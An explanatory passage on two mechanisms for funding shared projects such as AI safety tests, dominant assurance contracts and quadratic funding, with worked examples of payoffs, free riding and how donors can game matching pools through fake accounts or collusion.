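Some projects need money from several contributors, but the contributors do not trust one another to pay. An ordinary assurance contract, like those used by crowdfunding websites, collects pledges and charges nobody unless the pledges reach a target. Contributors no longer have to fear paying for a project that never happens, but each can still hope that the others will reach the target without them.

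In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, in which an organizer who fails to reach the target returns every pledge and pays a small bonus to each person who signed.

Suppose ten AI developers would each gain $150,000 from a shared set of safety tests that costs $1 million to build. An organizer asks each of them for $110,000 and promises a $5,000 bonus if fewer than ten sign. A developer's gain depends on what the other nine do:

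| The other nine developers | Gain from signing | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | $40,000 | 0 |
| At least one refuses | $5,000 | 0 |

Signing is better in both cases, so each developer should sign regardless of what it expects the others to do. This makes signing a "dominant" strategy, which gives the contract its name. If all ten sign, the organizer collects $1.1 million and keeps $100,000 for taking the risk. As with an advance purchase commitment for a vaccine, buyers pay only if they will get what they want.

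The arrangement works this well only when every signature is necessary. If the organizer needs eight signatures, a developer who expects eight competitors to sign does better by refusing and using the tests for free. But requiring all ten lets one developer who sees little value in the tests block the project, and the organizer must then pay $45,000 in bonuses to the other nine. The organizer also has to guess how much the project is worth to each company, and companies have reasons not to disclose this.

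Dominant assurance contracts therefore suit a small group that wants a specific product, such as a testing tool or an incident database. They are of little use for open-ended research, because the contributors could not agree on what they were buying.

### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding is a form of matching that gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018. Donors give to the projects they like, and a matching pool, which a government or a large foundation provides, tops up each project according to a formula:

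Total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the individual gifts. If four people give 1 each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16. They gave 4, so the matching pool adds 12. If one person gives 4, the project receives (√4)² = 4, and the pool adds nothing.

The formula is meant to correct free riding. In the four-donor example, a small increase in any donor's gift raises the total by about four times as much. Each donor therefore keeps giving as long as another dollar for the project is worth more than 25 cents to them. When all four stop at that point, the last dollar is worth $1 to them combined, which is Samuelson's condition for the right amount of a public good.

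That result assumes that donors act separately. A person with 4 to give can open four accounts and give 1 from each, which raises the project's total from 4 to 16. With 100 accounts giving 0.04 each, the same 4 becomes (100 × 0.2)² = 400. If the project belongs to the donor, they make a profit of 396 from the matching pool.

Checking identities stops fake accounts but not agreements between real people. Suppose four researchers each have a project and 4 to spend. If each gives 4 to their own project, the projects receive 16 in total and the pool adds nothing. If they instead agree to each give 1 to all four projects, each project receives 16, for a total of 64. The pool pays 48 of that, even though the researchers have spent no more and the projects are no better.

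Real matching pools are limited, so one group's collusion reduces what others receive. Suppose a pool of 12 is divided in proportion to the matches the formula calculates. An honest project with four gifts of 1 is due 12, and a fake one with 100 accounts is due 396. The honest project then receives only about 0.35, and the fake one receives the rest.

The pool's managers can reduce the match for people who often support the same projects. This makes collusion less profitable, but it also penalizes donors who agree with one another independently. In AI safety, collusion would be hard to distinguish from agreement because many donors know each other, read the same research and follow the same advisers.

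The method makes most sense for small, open projects with many users who can judge them, such as free testing software. The funding platform Gitcoin has used it for open-source software since 2019. The method is a bad way to decide which secret tests or expensive laboratories to fund, because few people can tell whether those are good.
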